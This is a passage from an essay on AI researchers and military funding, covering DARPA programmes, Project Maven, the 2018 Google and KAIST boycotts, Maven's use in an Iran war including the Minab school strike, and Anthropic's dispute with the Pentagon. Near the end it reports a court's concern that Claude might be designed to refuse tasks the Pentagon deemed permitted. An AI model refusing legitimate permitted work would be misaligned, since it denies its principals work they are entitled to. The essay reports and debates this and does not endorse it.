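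The argument works better for alignment researchers as a group. They are far fewer than ordinary AI engineers, so if all of them refused, the Pentagon would lose more in safety than in capability. But the supporters' calculation ignores that commanders may use a safer weapon more often. Suppose research makes an autonomous weapon half as likely to attack the wrong person on each mission, and commanders therefore send it on three times as many missions. It will then attack 50% more of the wrong people. If the Pentagon would fly those missions regardless, as its 2026 strategy suggests it might, the research saves lives.

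The supporters also dismissed the idea of giving AI firm principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. That was too quick, because AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests, with partial success. The larger obstacle is that the Pentagon has asked for models without restrictions on lawful military use.

Some researchers don't need to make this calculation, because they think American military power does good. In the discussion under Leinster's post, the mathematician Mike Shulman argued that the US military has a positive effect on the world overall and must keep improving its technology because its adversaries are certainly improving theirs. Leinster found that view of the military extraordinary. He didn't want the military to vanish overnight, which he thought would cause terrible conflicts, but he held researchers responsible for the predictable consequences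 of their actions. Studying DARPA's solicitations can't settle this disagreement, because it is about American foreign policy.

### Dual use in both directions

Defenders of DARPA often point to the civilian benefits of its research. Bryson wrote that anyone who rejects good research because the military paid for it should not use the internet. Rohde objects that this argument treats public benefit as a "spinoff" of weapons research. She is concerned about a $1.25 billion computing centre that the University of Michigan is planning with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The university has spoken of better brain surgery and weather forecasts, but 85 percent of the floor space will go to Los Alamos.

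A fair test is whether civilian money would have produced the same benefits. Sometimes no civilian money would have been available. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Village Voice that there were all kinds of technology only the Pentagon would fund.

DARPA's OPTIMA programme shows how hard it is to sort such research into military and civilian. The $78 million programme aims to develop chips that run AI with much less power and waste heat. In the podcast interview with Crootof, Frazier and colleagues raised the possibility that such a programme could feed an arms race. Crootof answered that technology is not neutral. She said that a toaster and a gun can both be used as weapons, but the gun is far more effective as one and very hard to use for toasting bread. A knife is harder to classify because it is designed to cut flesh,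 but not necessarily for violence. She compared many advances in AI to the knife. In such cases, she would consider what benefits and risks a programme adds to what others are already doing.

By that test OPTIMA looks fairly harmless, because chip companies spend far more than $78 million on making AI cheaper to run. For the same reason, DARPA can't take much credit for the civilian benefits. It has more influence over research that companies have little reason to fund, and the military purpose is likely to matter more in that research. Crootof thinks DARPA's staff have a moral responsibility to consider side effects, but no legal liability.

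Dual use can also harm civilian science. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned that the military value of AI could lead governments to restrict open research. AI researchers are used to publishing quickly and working with people in other countries. If governments come to regard their results as weapons technology, even researchers who never took military money may lose both freedoms. Rohde expects the Los Alamos partnership to bring more classification and less collaboration. One reader asked AE Studio who would own AICRAFT's results and what a researcher would have to do to publish them. The answer matters a good deal to the defence of AICRAFT as basic research, because civilian developers cannot learn from unpublished findings.

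### How free researchers are to refuse

Many researchers work at universities that could not easily give up the Pentagon's money. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI and robotics, received 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to a 2023 figure cited by Widder and colleagues. The university requires freedom to publish by default, but it allows restricted military work in separate units and, by exception, in academic departments. In a debate about ethics in its computer science school, people distinguished weapons research from other military research. They considered Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, to be military but not weapons research, because the university itself had not fitted any weapons to it.

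DARPA has deepened such ties by paying for shared research centres. *The Pentagon’s Quest for Academic Intelligence* (Klare, 2023) gives the example of JUMP, a microelectronics programme that began in 2018 with $200 million from DARPA. One of its centres, at Notre Dame, involved researchers from Cornell, Stanford, Purdue and several other universities. Klare found no sign of serious debate about the ethics of such arrangements on the campuses he examined.

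In May 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would pay much less towards the overheads of the research it funds, such as buildings and administration. Three university associations and 12 institutions sued. According to Jewish Currents (2025), they argued that this money supported research that had made the United States "the world's leading military superpower". Universities that make this argument cannot easily tell their staff that basic research has nothing to do with war.

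Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, recommend refusing military money where possible and seeking funding from civilian agencies, foundations and scientific societies instead. They argue that even basic research brings universities and the military closer and makes the relationship seem normal. They recognise that a tenured professor can refuse much more safely than a doctoral student, and that foreign students may run extra risks if they protest. They advise researchers who cannot avoid the money to examine how their work serves military plans and look for collective ways to "sabotage" those plans. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with accepting a grant honestly, and the first half of Potter's note applies directly to it.

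Most of the 160 American AI professionals in industry surveyed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did not share these objections to working on Pentagon-funded projects. In the results, published in 2020, 38 percent felt positive about such work, nearly 40 percent were neutral and just under a quarter felt negative. They were more willing to do it if the money was for basic research only, so the "basic research" label, which Widder and colleagues distrust, does seem to matter to potential recruits. The survey did not cover universities, and it is now dated because it came before both the boom in generative AI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

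Choosing civilian money instead has also become harder since June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a joint programme with the NSF, the agency where a researcher who refused DARPA money would normally apply. University teams are to work on 15 problems in three areas: understanding why AI systems behave as they do, keeping them under control, and protecting them from deliberate attack. AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems, which the programme will revisit every six months. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute.

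Many alignment researchers would want to study these problems whoever paid. The results could make civilian AI safer, and the programme is meant to combine academic talent with computing power and models that few universities could afford. But DARPA says it also expects the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, and describes the programme's purpose as closing the "mission-ready AI gap".

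## Project Maven and the boycotts: what refusal achieved

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, under its intelligence office rather than DARPA, to bring AI to soldiers. Maven still shapes the argument about DARPA because the 2018 protest against it set the pattern for refusing military AI work, and because its former chief engineer, Stephen Winchell, now runs the agency. Between the two jobs, Winchell, a physicist and former submarine officer, led work on AI and autonomy at the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, according to DARPA (2025).

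### The Google protest

In 2017 the US military had about 1,100 drones, which filmed far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google won a contract that September to supply machine learning that would detect vehicles and other objects in the footage, track them and flag images for a person to review. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor. Google executives played down the deal, saying it was worth $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

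Many Google employees first heard of the project in late February 2018. On 4 April some 3,000 of them published an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed in full. They asked Google to cancel the project immediately and to adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that once it had the software, the military could easily use it to help with such tasks. They also warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to recruit.

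By May nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, and about a dozen were resigning, according to Gizmodo (2018). Some of those leaving thought that people, rather than algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work. Others complained that executives had stopped listening to staff. Google said it was only providing open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used without its help.

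Academics joined in that same month with a letter organised through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Among those who wrote it were Lucy Suchman and Peter Asaro, both critics of DARPA's work, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reported more than 90 signers on the day of release. There were nearly 300 by 15 May, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). By 25 June there were 1,179. The signers included Severo Ornstein, Suchman's co-author in 1984.

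ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* went further than the employees had. The academics asked Google to end the contract, to promise not to develop military technology or let the military use people's personal data, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They disputed that Google was supplying only open-source software, since its engineers were helping too. They also predicted that commanders would be tempted to weaken or drop human review once they saw object recognition as reliable. Critics make the same argument about DARPA's research on trustworthy AI.

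On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would work on Maven until March 2019 and then let the contract lapse. According to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018), she gave the backlash as the reason, so there is little doubt that the protest caused the decision.

Later that month Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury. It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The employees eventually won their first demand, but only part of their second. The principles might not even have ruled out Maven, because Google could have argued that the main purpose of software for labelling video was to save analysts' time.

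### Allen's case for taking part

Gregory Allen, who had led a study of AI and national security for the US intelligence agencies, answered the protesters on 22 June. In *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), a *Nature* article that also appears on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, he wrote that refusals like Google's "create a great moral hazard". He thought armed forces would inevitably adopt AI, as they had adopted electricity, and that the change would bring many ethical and technical risks. In his view, the military would need talented researchers, including Google's, to help it act ethically. Allen also pointed out that the 4,000 signers were a small minority of Google's 85,000 employees.

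His argument depends on whether participating researchers get any say over those lines. Google's record in 2018 was not encouraging. When news of Maven broke, the company said it was drafting safeguards for its use of machine learning, and staff expected an update within weeks. By May, Gizmodo's sources had still seen no policy. Google released its principles only after the petition, the resignations and its decision to leave Maven.

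### The KAIST boycott

Another group of researchers had meanwhile won a promise in less than a week. KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems on 20 February 2018. A Korean newspaper reported that it would join "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised a boycott of KAIST by 56 researchers from 30 countries. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known in the field, as well as Suchman and Benjamin Kuipers.

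The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its projects until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) said they had already asked for this promise and had not received it. They went public on 4 April, the same day as Google's employees. Shin gave the assurance almost at once, and the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April (Conn, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, 2018).

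KAIST was easier to persuade than Google, and far easier than the Pentagon would be. A research university needs foreign colleagues and a good reputation among them, and the boycott threatened both. The researchers also asked for very little. KAIST denied that it had ever meant to build such weapons, so it could agree without closing the centre or ending its partnership with Hanwha. Taipei Times (2018) reported that the centre would still work on command and control, navigation for large undersea drones, and recognising and tracking objects. Google's work for Maven, which Walsh and Suchman opposed a month later, also involved recognising and tracking objects.

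Walsh accepted that AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields, but objected to letting machines decide who dies. Kuipers found Shin's answer satisfactory but said in Nextgov/FCW's *On AI and the military, researchers look to draw a line* that the intentions of a person or an organisation "can change at any time", as Google's later did.

### Maven without Google

Palantir, a data analysis company, took over as Maven's main contractor soon after Google left. In May 2024 the Army gave it a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System. The Army had asked for one bid and received one, according to DefenseScoop's *Palantir lands $480M Army contract for Maven artificial intelligence tech*. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike them. An operator can then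 order the strike from the same screen.

Allen later co-wrote a detailed account of the system, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The ceiling on Palantir's contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a permanent programme with its own budget line.

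Google removed its pledge against weapons work from its principles in February 2025.

An investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no evidence that Maven had protected civilians by making strikes more accurate, a benefit that defenders of military AI often claim. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reported that the military began using Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, while Google was still on the contract, and that civilian harm increased. But the number of strikes that Maven assisted is secret, so nobody outside the military can say how far the software was responsible.

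A better-documented case comes from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then decided to call in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale after it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

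On the first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. AP (2026) reported that by July the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that campaigns against AI weapons, wrote on 10 November that the inquiry was still going on (*Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI*, 2026).

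Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike concerns outdated intelligence. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility before it became a school. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was lost between systems that did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. CNN's sources said officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-check outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

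Accounts of AI's role conflict. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. But in September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished review who listed "overreliance" on AI among several causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, the retired general in that headline, has no official role in the inquiry.

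Even if AI did propose the school as a target, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has to approve each strike. At that pace, though, approval may be a weak check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that it might not be enough to keep people in control. The academics had expected in 2018 that human review would weaken as trust in the software grew. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab is the best evidence so far for that concern.

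### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took the approach Allen had advised, agreeing to work with the military and trying to set ethical limits from the inside. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks, where no other leading AI company had yet put its models. Claude became the language model inside Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

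Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance clashed with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the demand. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The war began two days later, with Claude still in Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that gives these dates.

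Anthropic sued and got a split result. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered permitted. The ruling is bad news for anyone who hopes to make military AI safer by giving it firm principles of its own, because the court accepted such principles as grounds for excluding the supplier.

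Employees of other AI companies also protested. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In late April, about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work (Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026)). Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon then, and later agreed to supply its technology on classified networks, as did OpenAI and SpaceX.

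### Displacement or delay

If the protesters wanted to keep this technology out of war, they failed. As Allen predicted, the military got its AI regardless. Palantir replaced Google, and several companies were ready to replace Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Google's departure slowed Maven, and the military was using the algorithms abroad before the employees wrote their letter.

His hope that participation would keep the military within ethical limits has fared worse. Anthropic's restrictions lasted only until the Pentagon objected. But they forced a public argument that two courts had to rule on, and a company that accepts every lawful use has no such influence.

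Some evidence also suggests that refusal causes problems for the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who oversees DARPA, said he could not simply switch on other models when the dispute with Anthropic began, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work. But he concluded that the Pentagon must never again depend on a single model, and if it succeeds, the next refusal will cause it fewer problems.

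The case for the 2018 protest rests mainly on Google's pledge. For more than six years, one of the world's strongest AI companies publicly ruled out building weapons, and it gave up a contract it had expected to become very profitable. No one can know what Google would otherwise have built. But Google could withdraw the pledge without anyone's consent, and it eventually did. The academics had also asked Google to support an international treaty, which would have been much harder to undo, but they did not get one.

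None of these campaigns targeted DARPA. The people who turned down its money, such as Kuipers, acted as individuals, and it is unclear whether AI researchers have ever organised a boycott of the agency. They would have some leverage, since DARPA depends on outsiders for both research and managers. But companies do far more of its research than universities do, so academics could not stop most of the work. They would also lose their own funding, whereas the researchers who boycotted KAIST gave up little more than visits and joint projects.

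DARPA would also find it hard to make a promise like KAIST's. It could agree not to fund certain research, but it cannot promise how the armed forces will use what it has already developed. A boycott would be more likely to succeed if it demanded something small that DARPA could do by itself, such as publishing the results of ASIMOV.
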